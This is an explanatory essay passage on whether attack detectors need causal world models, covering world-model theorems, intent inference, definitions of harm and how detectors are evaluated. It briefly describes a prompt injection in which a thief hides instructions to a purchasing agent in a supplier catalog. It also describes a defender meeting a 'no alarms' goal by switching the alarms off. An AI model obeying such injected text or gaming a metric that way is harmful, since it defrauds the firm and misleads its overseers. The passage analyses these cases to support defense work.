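Suppose that in a fraction $q$ of cases every supplier is a shell company, and that in the rest something prevents the loss. The probability of a loss is then $0.8q$. The detector should flag orders when this exceeds 0.5, so it switches from passing to flagging at $q = 0.625$. The outsider sees where it switches and calculates the probability of a loss when every supplier is a shell company, which is $0.5/0.625 = 0.8$.

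Now suppose that every supplier is genuine in a fraction $q$ of cases, and that a loss is certain in the rest. The probability of a loss is then $0.1q + (1-q) = 1 - 0.9q$. The detector switches at $q \approx 0.556$, and the outsider can calculate the 0.1 from that value.

Finally, the suppliers stay as they are in a fraction $q$ of cases, and a loss is again certain in the rest. The switch comes at $q \approx 0.578$, which gives a normal loss rate of 0.135. Since this rate is a weighted average of 0.8 and 0.1, the share of shell companies is $(0.135 - 0.1)/(0.8 - 0.1) = 0.05$.

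The outsider also learns that $X$ influences $Y$, because changing the suppliers changed the loss rate from 0.1 to 0.8. If only $Y$ influenced $X$, the loss rate would have been 0.135 both times.

An outsider can learn slightly less from a slightly worse detector. In the first of these experiments, the average scores for flagging and passing differ by $|1.6q - 1|$. A detector allowed a regret of 0.05 could therefore switch between flagging and passing anywhere from $q = 0.594$ to $q = 0.656$, and the outsider's estimate of the 0.8 would fall between 0.76 and 0.84.

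Nobody has to carry out these interventions for the detector to contain the model, because the information is in how the detector would respond to them. This holds even if no part of its program looks like a causal diagram. Richens and Everitt call the policy "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, which is a weaker claim than that the detector reasons with one.

The theorem also does not show that training can produce such a detector. Shell companies and losses might appear together in a firm's logs, but without further assumptions, the firm cannot determine which causes which, however many logs it has. Richens and Everitt describe this as a causal discovery problem hidden within the task of adapting to new conditions. A detector trained only on past records may be unable to solve it, however large its memory.

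### How much the model has to cover

The causal model in these theorems covers only the causes of the utility. If the firm scores its detector on money lost to fraud, the detector needs a model of suppliers, approvals and payments, including causes that no log records, but not of the chemical line. If the firm also counts injuries, the valve's leak rate becomes a cause of the utility, and a robust detector has to model it. If the firm counts anything that could harm it, the causes include much of chemistry, law and public opinion.

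What the model must cover therefore depends on which harms the defender has to catch. This partly supports the claim that the model must be general, which holds for a defender who must catch every kind of harm but not for one with a narrower job. The theorem also does not require everything to be in one model. A firm could run ten detectors, each with its own definition of harm and its own narrow model, as Drexler's proposal would suggest. It would still miss harms that none of the ten definitions included.

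The theorems also assume that the detector knows which shift has happened. In the example, the detector knew when to switch only because it was told the value of $q$. A real attacker does not reveal what has changed. Richens and Everitt chose the easier task on purpose, because any knowledge a system needs for known shifts is also needed for unknown ones. A system that does well without being told about the shift would do just as well if it were told and ignored the information. The assumption therefore does not weaken the argument that a model is necessary.

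The converse, that a causal model is enough to recognize unanticipated attacks, has weaker support. Richens and Everitt also proved that an accurate causal model is enough to find good policies under known shifts, but a defender with a perfect model could still fail if it did not know what the attacker had changed. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) proposes a way to plan in such cases by tracking how likely each combination of current state and underlying shift is. This method still requires a causal model that can represent the possible shifts.

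A more serious gap for unanticipated attacks is that the theorems exclude shifts that add new variables. They can still cover some attacks that surprise the designers, because the variables belong to the environment and can include a valve's leak rate even if nobody at the firm ever measured it. But suppose the firm lets an AI agent place its orders, and a thief hides instructions to the agent in a supplier's catalog. What the agent reads and obeys is now a cause of losses, and the old environment had no such variable. New classes of attack may often add variables in this way. A defender would probably need at least as much knowledge to cope with them, but the theorems do not prove that.

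The detector must also do well under every mixture of local interventions on every variable, and no deployed detector comes near that. Richens and Everitt expect that a system robust to fewer shifts must have learned some causal knowledge, though less than the full network. A firm that only wants to catch more thefts than it does now may need only quite a poor model, or perhaps none.

### Systems that act

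A second theorem from DeepMind, in *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), is about agents that pursue goals over many steps. The environment has a finite number of states, and an agent can get from any state to any other. Each goal is a sequence of up to $n$ subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another. The theorem applies to agents whose probability of success on each such goal is at least $1-\delta$ times that of the best possible agent.

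Let $P$ be the true probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. Richens and colleagues proved that one can extract an estimate $\hat{P}$ from the agent's choices, with an error of at most

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For $P = 0.5$, $n = 51$ and an agent as good as the best ($\delta = 0$), the bound is $\sqrt{0.5/50} = 0.1$. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best one ($\delta = 0.9$) has the same bound at $n = 501$. So even an unreliable agent must have learned a lot about its environment if it can pursue long enough sequences of goals.

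The extraction method resembles the one in the two-variable example. The goals let the agent choose between two bets, for instance that an action will produce a certain result at most 20 times in 50 attempts, or that it will produce it more often. The agent's first action commits it to one bet. As the threshold, here 20, changes, the value at which the agent switches bets shows roughly how likely it takes the result to be.

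The estimate is much worse for rare events, relative to their probability. If $P = 0.01$, the bound for the best agent with $n = 51$ is about 0.02, which is twice the probability itself. An agent could therefore do very well at its ordinary goals without having learned whether something happens once in a hundred times or almost never. This matters to defenders because attacks are usually a very small share of activity.

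Richens and colleagues also tested agents that violated the theorem's assumptions. In a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, these agents failed completely at some goals. The models extracted from them were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The result is different for myopic agents, which care only about what happens immediately after their first action. Richens and colleagues proved that even an optimal myopic agent's choices place no useful limit on any of these probabilities. An agent needs a world model for long-range competence, but not necessarily for one-step competence.

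This theorem therefore applies to responders more than to judges. A responder that must contain an intruder, keep payments running and restore the logs is pursuing a sequence of goals, and to do that well in general it needs a model of what its actions lead to. A judge that returns a number and halts has no such sequence to pursue. It may still need a causal model under the 2024 theorem, but that requirement depends on robustness to shifts rather than on long-range goals.

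The 2025 theorem assumes that the probabilities stay the same, so it isn't really about changed conditions either. Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. For example, if two features of the environment always change together, an agent can plan well without knowing which causes the other, until somebody intervenes on one of them.

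#### Hidden states and average performance

The original proof assumed that the agent sees the whole state of the environment and never chooses at random. Cifuentes (2026) removed both assumptions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, provided that $\delta$ is below one half. The limit is needed because an agent that chose between the two bets by coin toss would always have at least half the best chance of success, yet its choices would reveal nothing.

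Cifuentes noticed that, strangely, the extension holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, so the agent can achieve a goal without ever finding out that it has. This is possible because the goals refer to the hidden states. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an optimal agent might need no model of the hidden world.

A firm could evaluate a defender by a goal about the hidden state, such as "no money goes to thieves", or by one about observations, such as "no alarms appear on the dashboard". A defender could meet the second goal without learning anything about theft, for example by switching off the alarms.

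*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes good performance on average instead of on every goal. The proof again uses bets. Suppose one outcome has a probability of 80% and the other 20%. A system that always bet on the less likely outcome would succeed only a quarter as often as the best system, a relative regret of 75%. A system with regret of at most 5% on this bet can therefore choose the less likely outcome no more than about 7% of the time. But if the probabilities are 51% and 49%, always choosing the less likely outcome gives a regret of only about 4%, so a system could stay within the 5% limit without knowing which outcome is more likely.

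Competence thus forces a system to learn only the distinctions that its tasks test by a clear margin. Nayebi writes that no such theorem can make an agent distinguish states "that are never tested by the goals". This extends the point about the scope of harm to systems that act under partial information. A defender that nobody ever tests on leaking valves need not know anything about them. (Nayebi also showed that the extracted model does not in general settle what would have happened if someone had acted differently, which some definitions of harm require.)

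In the part of Nayebi's work on hidden states, the system gives its predictions in a report that doesn't affect the environment, so it resembles a judge more than the agents in the 2025 theorem do. If a firm tested a judge on enough questions about what would follow from various sequences of actions, the judge would need a predictive model to answer well, even though it never chose an action that changed anything.

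### The good regulator theorem

People who argue that control requires a model often cite a much older paper, Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970). They considered a regulator that responds to a system's state to keep the outcome steady, and measured its success by the entropy of the outcome, which is low when the outcome is predictable. They proved that the simplest of the best regulators always gives the same response to the same state. They call such a regulator a model of the system because its responses are a mapping from the system's states.

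This is a very weak sense of "model". The mapping can be constant, so a regulator that does the same thing whatever happens can qualify if that keeps the outcome steady. The theorem also defines success oddly, as a predictable outcome. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) repeats an example of a thermostat that counts as a good regulator because it reliably heats a room to 350°F. Conant and Ashby themselves granted that some of the best regulators are not models, but called those regulators unnecessarily complex.

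*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) gives conditions under which a regulator must store a model. The conditions are that it receives information early but decides later, its memory is limited, and later information can present it with many different problems. Because it cannot know which problem is coming, it does best to store everything the early information implies about the system's state and nothing else. A defender with an open-ended job faces a similar problem, since it does not know which early events will matter, while one that watches for a single kind of theft can discard most of them.

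In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) proved a version of the theorem that holds for every good regulator by changing what it means to have a model. In their version, an observer can always interpret the regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them. But those beliefs may be trivial, and they depend partly on the observer's choice of interpretation. The result is therefore too weak to show that a detector needs to understand an attack.

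### From competence to a model, but not from a model to agency

All of these theorems about world models start with a competent system and conclude that it has a model. The proofs do not support the separate claim that a system with a general model will also have agency. The use of "agents" in the titles can obscure this. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), following Richens and Everitt, defines an agent as a map from interventions to policies. The detector in the two-variable example is an agent by that definition, even if it is a printed table that lists "flag" or "pass" for each value of $q$. It has hardly any agency in the sense that matters for bounded services, because it cannot act on the world and pursues no goals.

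Richens and colleagues describe a relation between a goal, a world model and a policy, in which any two help to determine the third. A model alone determines neither the goal nor the policy. Planning derives a policy from a model and a goal, and an agent's goal can be inferred from its policy and a model. Their theorem recovers the model from a policy and a goal.

But a model makes it much easier to act well once somebody supplies a goal. Richens and Everitt proved that an accurate causal model can be used to find good policies for any utility defined on its variables, without further data. A model that lets a detector score thefts accurately could therefore also help a thief choose which theft to attempt.

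## Inferring intent and harm from a sequence of actions

Someone who makes a plan starts from a goal and looks for actions that will achieve it. Intent inference, which means estimating an actor's goal from the actions, runs this process backwards. Bayes' rule connects the two directions:

$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{actions}) \propto P(\text{actions} \mid \text{goal}) \times P(\text{goal}).$$

The prior, $P(\text{goal})$, is how common the goal is among people in that position. The likelihood, $P(\text{actions} \mid \text{goal})$, is the probability that somebody with that goal would act this way. A detector multiplies the two for every goal on its list and rescales the results so they add up to 1.

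### The purchasing case in numbers

Suppose that one in a thousand cases like the packaging order is a theft, so that the prior odds of fraud are 1 to 999. Each step then has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely a thief is to take it than an honest clerk. With some invented ratios, the odds develop as follows:

| Step | Likelihood ratio | Odds of theft | Probability of theft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
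| Before any step | – | 1 to 999 | 0.1% |
| Adds a new supplier | 2 | 2 to 999 | 0.2% |
| Raises the approval limit | 3 | 6 to 999 | 0.6% |
| Splits the order | 5 | 30 to 999 | 2.9% |
| Schedules payment for a holiday | 4 | 120 to 999 | 10.7% |
| Keeps logs for a shorter time | 10 | 1,200 to 999 | 54.6% |

None of the steps is strong evidence by itself. A firm that saw only the change to the logs would put the probability of theft at 1%. All five steps together raise the probability to about 55%, while the other four without the change to the logs would raise it to only about 11%.

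Multiplying the ratios assumes that the steps are independent once the goal is fixed, which is probably false here. Raising the limit and splitting the order may be a single decision. If so, the firm should count it once, and dropping the factor of 3 lowers the final probability to 29%. But an honest clerk who has just raised the limit may have little reason to split orders as well. If that makes the ratio for the split 15 instead of 5, the probability rises to 78%. Choosing between these corrections requires some idea of why a person would do both.

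The ratios raise the same problem. A firm with records of many past thefts could count how often thieves shortened the logs and how often honest clerks did. No such records exist for an unanticipated attack, so the factor of 10 must come from somewhere else, presumably from knowing that a missing log helps a thief a great deal but saves anyone else only a little storage space.

### Getting the ratios from a planner

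Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, turned this kind of knowledge into a calculation. Their model assumes that people choose roughly efficient means to their goals. For each possible goal, it computes the expected cost $c(a)$ of reaching the goal by starting with action $a$, and gives that action a probability proportional to $e^{-\beta c(a)}$. In the model, people nearly always choose the action with the lowest expected cost if $\beta$ is large, but often choose others if $\beta$ is small.

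The researchers compared the model with human judgment. In their first experiment, 16 people watched animated circles move through simple mazes toward one of three marked goals, and rated how likely each goal was whenever the animation paused. Some mazes had a wall with a gap in it. When a circle went around the wall, people rated the goal that the gap led to most directly as less likely, because a circle heading there would have gone through the gap. A version of the model in which goals could change along the way had a correlation of 0.97 with people's ratings.

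The same reasoning applies to the split order. A clerk whose warehouse is full could place one order with three delivery dates and ask for a second signature, so placing three separate orders would be needlessly roundabout.

In *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, Ramírez and Geffner proposed a method that needs only two calculations per goal. Let $O$ be the observed actions. A planning program finds the cheapest way to achieve the goal $G$ that includes $O$, and the cheapest way that does not. If the costs are $c(G,O)$ and $c(G,\bar{O})$, then

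$$\frac{P(O \mid G)}{P(\bar{O} \mid G)} = e^{-\beta\,[c(G,O) - c(G,\bar{O})]}.$$

Suppose $\beta = 1$ and placing three orders takes anyone 3 units of effort. For an honest clerk, a single order with a second signature takes 1.6 units. Splitting the order takes 1.4 units more, so the probability that an honest clerk does it is $e^{-1.4}/(1+e^{-1.4})$, or about 0.20. For a thief, the single order counts as 8 units, because the second approver may well notice something. Splitting is now 5 units lower, and its probability is about 0.99. The likelihood ratio is therefore $0.99/0.20$, or about 5, as in the table. The effort values are guesses, but a defender can make them without having seen a theft by split order.

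In one test, Ramírez and Geffner's method had to infer the goal of a simulated hacker who might break into servers, vandalize them, steal information, or do several of these. There were up to 180 possible actions and an average of 15 possible goals. When the method was given a tenth of the hacker's actions, the true goal was always among those it ranked most likely, and on average fewer than two goals shared that rank. With half the actions, it always ranked the true goal alone as most likely.

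This is good evidence that a narrow world model can be enough. The method had no library of attack plans, only a description of what each action does, and that description covered only servers. However, the true goal was always on the list of possible goals, and the simulated hackers always followed a shortest plan and never tried to hide what they were doing.

Some evidence also suggests that a detector may not need a planner. Baker and colleagues tested a crude rule that whatever the circle has just moved toward is probably its goal. The rule's correlation with people's ratings was 0.96, almost as high as the best model's. It failed mainly when the latest moves fit two goals equally well and only the earlier path favored one. Such cases were rare in the mazes, but an attacker who knew the rule would create them on purpose.

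### A goal that is not on the list

If a detector's list of possible goals includes honest purchasing and theft but not sabotage, it gives sabotage a prior probability of zero, and no evidence can raise that probability. The detector will attribute the leaking valve to thrift or carelessness. Baker and colleagues' simplest model had this problem because it allowed only one fixed goal per path and so had to treat any detour as noise. It fitted people's ratings considerably worse than the other versions did, with a correlation of 0.82.

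Adding an entry for "some other goal" would cover goals missing from the list, but the detector would need to estimate how likely each action is under that entry, and nobody can say how a person with an unspecified goal would act. If the entry allows for any action, it gains probability whenever the clerk does something unlikely under the listed goals. The detector would then flag unusual behavior, whether or not it is harmful.

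A better repair is to generate goals instead of listing them. In another version of Baker and colleagues' model, the circle could stop anywhere on its way to a marked goal, so the model could explain detours to unmarked places. *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) extended inverse planning to social goals, such as helping or hindering somebody else's attempt to climb a hill. A single goal of this type, such as "hinder the firm", can cover sabotage using valves, forged safety certificates and anything else that gets in the firm's way.

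But to calculate how likely a saboteur is to buy a particular valve, the detector must predict that the valve will leak and that a leak would hinder a chemical plant. The detector can therefore use a short list of goals even when the attack is new, but it must be able to predict consequences across the full range of sabotage it has to catch.

### An attacker who acts exactly as an honest person would

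Suppose a thief takes every step exactly as often as an honest clerk would, and in the same combinations. Every likelihood ratio is then 1, and the probability of theft stays at 0.1% however many steps the detector records. A better model does not help, because the record contains no information about the goal. In the mazes, people rated two goals about equally likely while the circle was on the shortest path to both.

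Perfect imitation, though, would make most attackers give up much of what they hoped to gain. A thief who imitates honest clerks cannot shorten the logs, so an auditor can still find out what happened. If the record includes deliveries, the thief also has to deliver packaging, which defeats the purpose of the theft. Imitation suits sabotage better, because honest clerks sometimes buy bad valves.

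No judge can tell a saboteur from a careless buyer if their records are the same, though an investigator might find messages between the buyer and a competitor. A detector can sometimes predict harm without inferring intent, by examining the valve instead of the buyer. If the order includes a part number, and the detector has data showing that this part corrodes in contact with the plant's chemicals, it can flag the order regardless of who placed it or why.

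### Two definitions of harm

Predicting harm requires a definition of it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, start from the most widely accepted account in philosophy, on which an action harms a person if that person would have been better off without it. Let $a$ be the action, $x$ the circumstances, $y$ the outcome and $U$ the person's utility. Let $\bar{a}$ be a default action, such as giving no treatment, and $Y_{\bar{a}}$ the outcome that it would have produced. The harm is

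$$h(a,x,y) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max\{0,\; U(\bar{a},x,Y_{\bar{a}}) - U(a,x,y)\} \mid a,x,y\right].$$

The maximum ensures that only the cases in which the person would have done better count as harm.

Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have the same survival rate, but half of the patients killed by treatment 2, or 10% of everyone who receives it, would have recovered untreated. Treatment 1 never kills a patient who would have lived without it. Survival rates alone cannot reveal this difference. To recognize it, a detector needs information about what would have happened without the treatment, in addition to what each treatment leads to.

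Richens and colleagues then consider systems that lack this knowledge. They call an objective factual if it scores only the circumstances, the action and the actual outcome, as standard machine learning objectives do. An action is strictly harmful if some other action is at least as good for the person on average and has less expected harm. They prove that for every factual objective, a policy with the best possible score is strictly harmful after some change in how outcomes come about. This holds even if the system retrains under the new conditions. The proof requires that the person's preferences depend on outcomes and not just on the system's action.

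If a designer knows that treatment 2 is the dangerous one and subtracts extra points for deaths that follow it, the system correctly prefers treatment 1. Suppose conditions then change so that treatment 1 cures 80% and kills 20%, while treatment 2 is harmless. Both survival rates are still 80%, so the scores stay the same and the system keeps choosing treatment 1. Retraining does not help, because the new data look the same as the old data. An objective that directly subtracts a multiple of the expected harm avoids this problem under every such change.

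The theorem is slightly weaker than it sounds, because an objective counts as harmful if even one of its best policies is harmful. When the objective is the person's own average utility, the harmful action can only tie with a harmless one, since an action with lower average utility would not be among the best.

For defense, the theorem matters mainly to responders, since a judge does not choose between treatments. If a firm scores its responder on total money lost, \$10,000 taken by a thief counts the same as \$10,000 lost because the responder froze honest payments. To tell these apart, the responder needs a model of what would have happened if it had left the payments alone. But that model can be narrow, since the proof does not require it to cover more than the decision at hand.

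Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, offer a rival definition. An action harms a person if it meets two conditions:

1. The outcome is worse for the person than a default level of utility.
2. The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

"Caused" has a technical sense here. To test for it, one imagines the alternative action while holding some other facts as they actually were. This deals with cases in which a second threat was waiting. If one thief empties an account a minute before another thief would have, the firm would have lost the money anyway, and a simple comparison of outcomes finds no harm. On the rival definition, one can hold fixed the fact that the second thief took nothing, and the first thief's action then counts as the cause. (Richens and colleagues handle such cases with a more complicated version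 of their formula.)

Whether someone has been harmed depends largely on the default level. In the United States, a waiter can expect a tip, so a customer who leaves none harms the waiter. In much of Europe, the same omission is not a harm. The actions, causes and money are the same in both places, and only the default differs. Beckers and colleagues consider this dependence on the default an advantage because it makes clear what people disagree about.

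They also define "strict" harm, which excludes cases where the alternative would have been even worse. A responder that stops a theft by freezing all payments, and so delays a shipment, has harmed the firm. The harm is not strict if the only alternative was to let the theft go ahead, but it is strict if the responder could have phoned an approver instead. Whether harm counts as strict therefore depends on which alternatives the modeler includes.

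Beckers and colleagues object that the formula for counterfactual harm can miss clear cases of harm. In their example, a doctor follows the guidelines and harms a patient by prescribing a drug that causes a rare and terrible reaction. If following the guidelines is the default action, the formula gives zero. Richens and colleagues reply that the rival definition finds harm in some harmless actions and takes too much computation except in small models. A defender could probably use either definition, but both require somebody to choose a default, which causal knowledge alone cannot determine.

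### How far past behavior fixes future behavior

The harm that an unfinished series of actions will do depends on what the actor does next. One way to predict this is from what the actor has done before. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out how far such prediction can go for an AI system under favorable assumptions. It assumes that the AI acts on a consistent world model, always chooses what that model implies is best, and is right about the effects of its actions in the environment where the observer has watched it. It also assumes that the observer knows the AI's goal and has unlimited data.

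In the main example, an AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1 and tries to make as many patients healthy as possible. Then the patients start taking a second drug, which sets everyone's blood pressure to a level that 40% of them already had. The observer wants to know which treatment the AI will now prefer.

Nothing has changed for the 40%. Treatment 1 makes all of them healthy and treatment 0 makes half of them healthy, so treatment 1 has an advantage of $0.4 - 0.2 = 0.2$. Nobody has ever seen the other 60% at this blood pressure. The AI might believe that treatment 1 cures all of them and treatment 0 cures none, or the reverse, so they could add anything from $-0.6$ to $0.6$. In the AI's model, the total advantage of treatment 1 is therefore between $-0.4$ and $0.8$, which means the advantage of treatment 0 could be as low as $-0.8$.

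The observer can rule out one treatment only if the other's lowest possible advantage is above zero. The two lowest values are $-0.4$ and $-0.8$, so the AI might choose either treatment. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that fit all the data equally well. In one, treatment 1 would make 80% of patients healthy and treatment 0 would make 20% healthy. In the other, treatment 1 would make 40% healthy and treatment 0 would make 80% healthy.

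Prediction becomes easier when the new conditions were already common. If 80% of patients had been at the new blood pressure and treatment 1 had an advantage of 0.4 among them, the remaining 20% could not reverse it. Weaker assumptions make prediction harder. If the AI's beliefs about its original environment may be slightly wrong, the bounds of $-0.4$ and $-0.8$ widen to $-0.55$ and $-0.88$ in one version of the example. If the observer knows only that something about blood pressure will change, they cannot rule anything out from past behavior.

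This AI is in a similar position to a purchasing clerk who has behaved perfectly for ten years under a \$10,000 spending limit. The clerk's record shows what they do under that limit, but it may not determine what they will do once the limit is gone. The result is about prediction, so a detector can avoid it if it only has to classify completed actions, but not if it has to stop an attack halfway.

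Experiments can reveal which cue an agent is following when observation alone does not. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2020) describes two agents trained to collect a reward at one end of a T-shaped maze. Agent A trained only in mazes where the type of floor, grass or sand, matched the reward's side. Agent B trained in every combination of the two. In mazes where the floor and reward still matched, both agents went left 99.6% of the time when the reward was on the left. When the researchers moved the reward independently of the floor, agent B still went left 99.6% of the time when the reward was there, but agent A did so only 53.6% of the time because it had been following the floor.

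A firm can run such an experiment too, for example by offering the clerk a different supplier with the same packaging, price and delivery dates. An honest clerk has no reason to refuse. An investigator would need to run the test, though, and a thief who recognizes it can accept the offer and try again later.

### What an actor intends

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) uses the same idea to define intention. Roughly, an actor intends to cause an outcome with an action if some other action would be just as good for the actor, provided it was also guaranteed to cause that outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and the fire destroys Alice's car. If Bob were guaranteed the money anyway, he would leave the garage alone, so he intends to collect the money. He would still burn the garage if the car were guaranteed to be destroyed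 anyway, so destroying the car is a side effect, even if he knew it would happen.

In the purchasing case, one can ask whether the clerk would still place the orders if the shell company were certain to receive \$57,000 anyway. A thief would not, so the thief intends the payment. The definition also covers means to an end. A thief would not need to split the order if something else kept the second approver away, so the thief also intends to avoid the approver.

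The formal definition compares the actor's policy $\pi$ with an alternative $\hat{\pi}$. The actor intends a set of outcomes if $\hat{\pi}$ would be at least as good as $\pi$ once those outcomes were fixed at the values that $\pi$ gives them, and if no smaller set of outcomes meets this condition. The comparison uses the actor's own beliefs, so a clerk who pays a shell company because of a forged email from the finance director does not intend a theft, although the log of the clerk's actions may look exactly like a thief's.

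Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner proposed an earlier causal definition of intent. As Ward and colleagues restate it, an actor intends to bring about an outcome if the actor means to influence the relevant variable and the outcome is possible and the best available. Ward and colleagues object that this definition can count people as intending things they cannot affect. Suppose a video service tries to keep people watching, and the best result would be for a viewer to fall asleep with the app on. The service cannot make anyone fall asleep, but under the earlier definition it intends this outcome and not the ordinary viewing it works to produce. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, an actor can intend only what it believes its action can cause.

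Their definition also makes it possible to test for intent by guaranteeing an outcome and seeing whether the actor then does something else. When a user asked the language model GPT-4 about taking aspirin for a possible heart attack, it told the user to call emergency services. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 gave advice about aspirin instead, which suggests that it had intended the user to get an ambulance.

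The test can give the wrong answer. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive when a user asked, but refused when the user added "I already know how to make C-4". Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, and stopped because the user already knew how. More likely, the added sentence made the danger obvious. Ward and colleagues proved that the test agrees with their definition if the actor makes the best choice under every change and changes its behavior only when it gains by doing so. Real systems meet these conditions only approximately, and an attacker who knows about the test has a reason to violate them.

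### Whether predicted consequences are enough

A detector that can predict the consequences of actions may not need to infer intent. That depends on cases where harm is accidental or an attempted attack does no harm.

A careless clerk who buys the leaking valve endangers the plant as much as a saboteur does, and the firm wants to know in both cases. A detector that looks for harmful consequences works better here than one that looks for bad intentions, which would let the careless order through. Intent matters afterwards, when the firm responds, because replacing the valve solves the problem if the purchase was a mistake, but a saboteur will look for another way to cause a leak.

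Authorized testing is harder. A firm may hire testers to break into its network and copy files. They intend to do both, as a thief would, so the definition of intention does not separate them from thieves at that level. They differ from thieves in having permission and in what they will do with the files. On Beckers and colleagues' approach, the default could include the permission. A firm that has agreed to a test outage on Thursday afternoon cannot expect its systems to work then, so the outage is no harm. In either case, the detector needs to know about the contract. Somebody can put the contract in the record, so the detector needs no insight into the testers' minds, but this gives thieves a reason to pose as testers.

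In a failed attack, the attacker intends harm but causes none. If the bank happens to reject the payment to the shell company, the firm loses nothing, so Richens and colleagues' formula gives zero harm for the actual outcome. The formula can also give the harm expected before the outcome is known, which was substantial in this case. A detector that uses expected harm will therefore catch most failed attacks. It will miss attempts that could never have succeeded, such as malicious code written for a program the firm does not use. The firm would still want to know about these, because the attacker may come back with code that works.

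In an unfinished attack, the two questions merge. Until the holiday, the \$57,000 is still in the firm's account, and whether the firm loses it depends on what the people involved do next. Baker and colleagues predict future actions by averaging over goals:

$$P(\text{next actions} \mid \text{past actions}) = \sum_{\text{goal}} P(\text{next actions} \mid \text{goal})\, P(\text{goal} \mid \text{past actions}).$$

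Suppose that a thief would certainly complete the theft and that an honest order would cost the firm nothing extra. With a 55% probability of theft, the expected loss is about \$31,000. If the logs had not been changed, it would still be about \$6,000, which is easily enough to justify a phone call to the packaging company. The firm can make the call without deciding whether the clerk is a thief, but its estimate of the loss already includes an estimate of the clerk's intent.

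A detector with enough similar cases to learn from could predict the loss directly from the log entries, without inferring the clerk's goals. An unanticipated attack has no similar cases, so the detector has to predict the loss from what the clerk might want and what the remaining steps would achieve.

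## Experiments on attacks the detector had not seen

If recognizing new attacks requires reasoning from goals and consequences, a detector with broad knowledge should catch more of them than one that has only learned from past cases. Researchers published many relevant comparisons of detectors in 2025 and 2026, but most tested new examples of familiar attacks, and the detectors compared usually differed in several ways besides breadth of knowledge.

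### What a fair test needs

A fair test would withhold whole classes of attack from training. Suppose a firm has records of 1,000 thefts through sham suppliers. To test whether a detector can recognize unanticipated attacks, the firm would have to remove all 1,000 from training, along with every rule that describes them, and see whether a detector trained on other kinds of fraud flags them. Training on 800 of the thefts and testing on the other 200 would show only whether the detector can recognize sham suppliers after seeing examples of them.

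The competing detectors should also get the same evidence. If a language model reads the supplier's emails while the other detector gets only dates and amounts, the result may just show that emails are useful. The detectors should have the same false alarm rate, since any detector can catch more attacks by flagging more events. Researchers should also set the alarm threshold, the score above which an event counts as suspicious, before they look at the test data, because a defender cannot tune a detector on attacks that haven't happened yet.

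General models are harder to test because their training data is so broad. A fraud may be missing from the examples that researchers gave the model but described in a news article in its training data. The most reliable test uses attacks that first appeared after training ended. *UniDetect* (2026), which uses language models to find fraud on blockchains, takes a weaker precaution. It removes account identifiers from the data and bars the models from looking up published fraud reports. This keeps a model from recognizing a notorious account, but the model may still have learned from its training data how the fraud worked.

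Harmless cases matter as much as attacks in these experiments, because without them a model that treats everything odd as an attack could get a high score. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) includes harmless scenarios built to resemble a detector's false alarms.

### The arithmetic of rare attacks

The base rate is the share of all events that are attacks, and in practice it is tiny. Suppose a firm's systems record 10 million events a day, of which 10 are attacks. A detector catches 90% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of honest events. On an average day it produces

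$$10 \times 0.9 = 9 \text{ hits} \quad\text{and}\quad 9{,}999{,}990 \times 0.001 \approx 10{,}000 \text{ false alarms}.$$

The firm's analysts would have to check about 1,100 alarms for each attack they found, and they would probably stop reading them carefully within a week.

Now add a general model as a judge that catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of honest events. It would be a poor replacement for the first detector, because reading all 10 million events would produce about 100,000 false alarms a day. But if it reads only what the first detector flagged, it leaves

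$$9 \times 0.9 \approx 8 \text{ hits} \quad\text{and}\quad 10{,}000 \times 0.01 = 100 \text{ false alarms}.$$

About one alarm in 13 is now real, but this comes with one missed attack and about 10,000 calls to the general model each day.

This calculation assumes that the two stages make mistakes independently, on both attacks and honest events, but they may not. The first detector flags honest events that look strange, and the judge is also most likely to get these wrong. If the judge wrongly flags 20% of these events instead of 1%, the analysts get 2,000 false alarms a day. Harmless cases that resemble the first detector's false alarms are therefore very useful in a test.

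The first stage may be the bigger problem for unanticipated attacks. If it catches 90% of familiar attacks but only 20% of some new class, the two stages together can catch at most 20% of that class, however much the judge knows. A firm could lower the first detector's threshold, but it would then pay for more calls to the judge and have to tolerate more false alarms.

Most of the experiments report an F1 score, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of alarms that are real, and recall is the share of attacks that the detector catches. With precision $P$ and recall $R$,

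$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

A perfect detector has an F1 of 100%. The score is easy to misread because it depends heavily on the base rate. *AMLworld-Compact* (2026) tested recent language models on 198 cases from a money laundering dataset, 22 from each of nine classes, eight of which were illicit. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a general model, reached an F1 of 93.5% at separating illicit from honest cases. But a program that called every case illicit would have scored 94.1%, with a precision of 176/198 and perfect recall. The models also did badly at naming the type of laundering, with a best average F1 across the classes of 30%.

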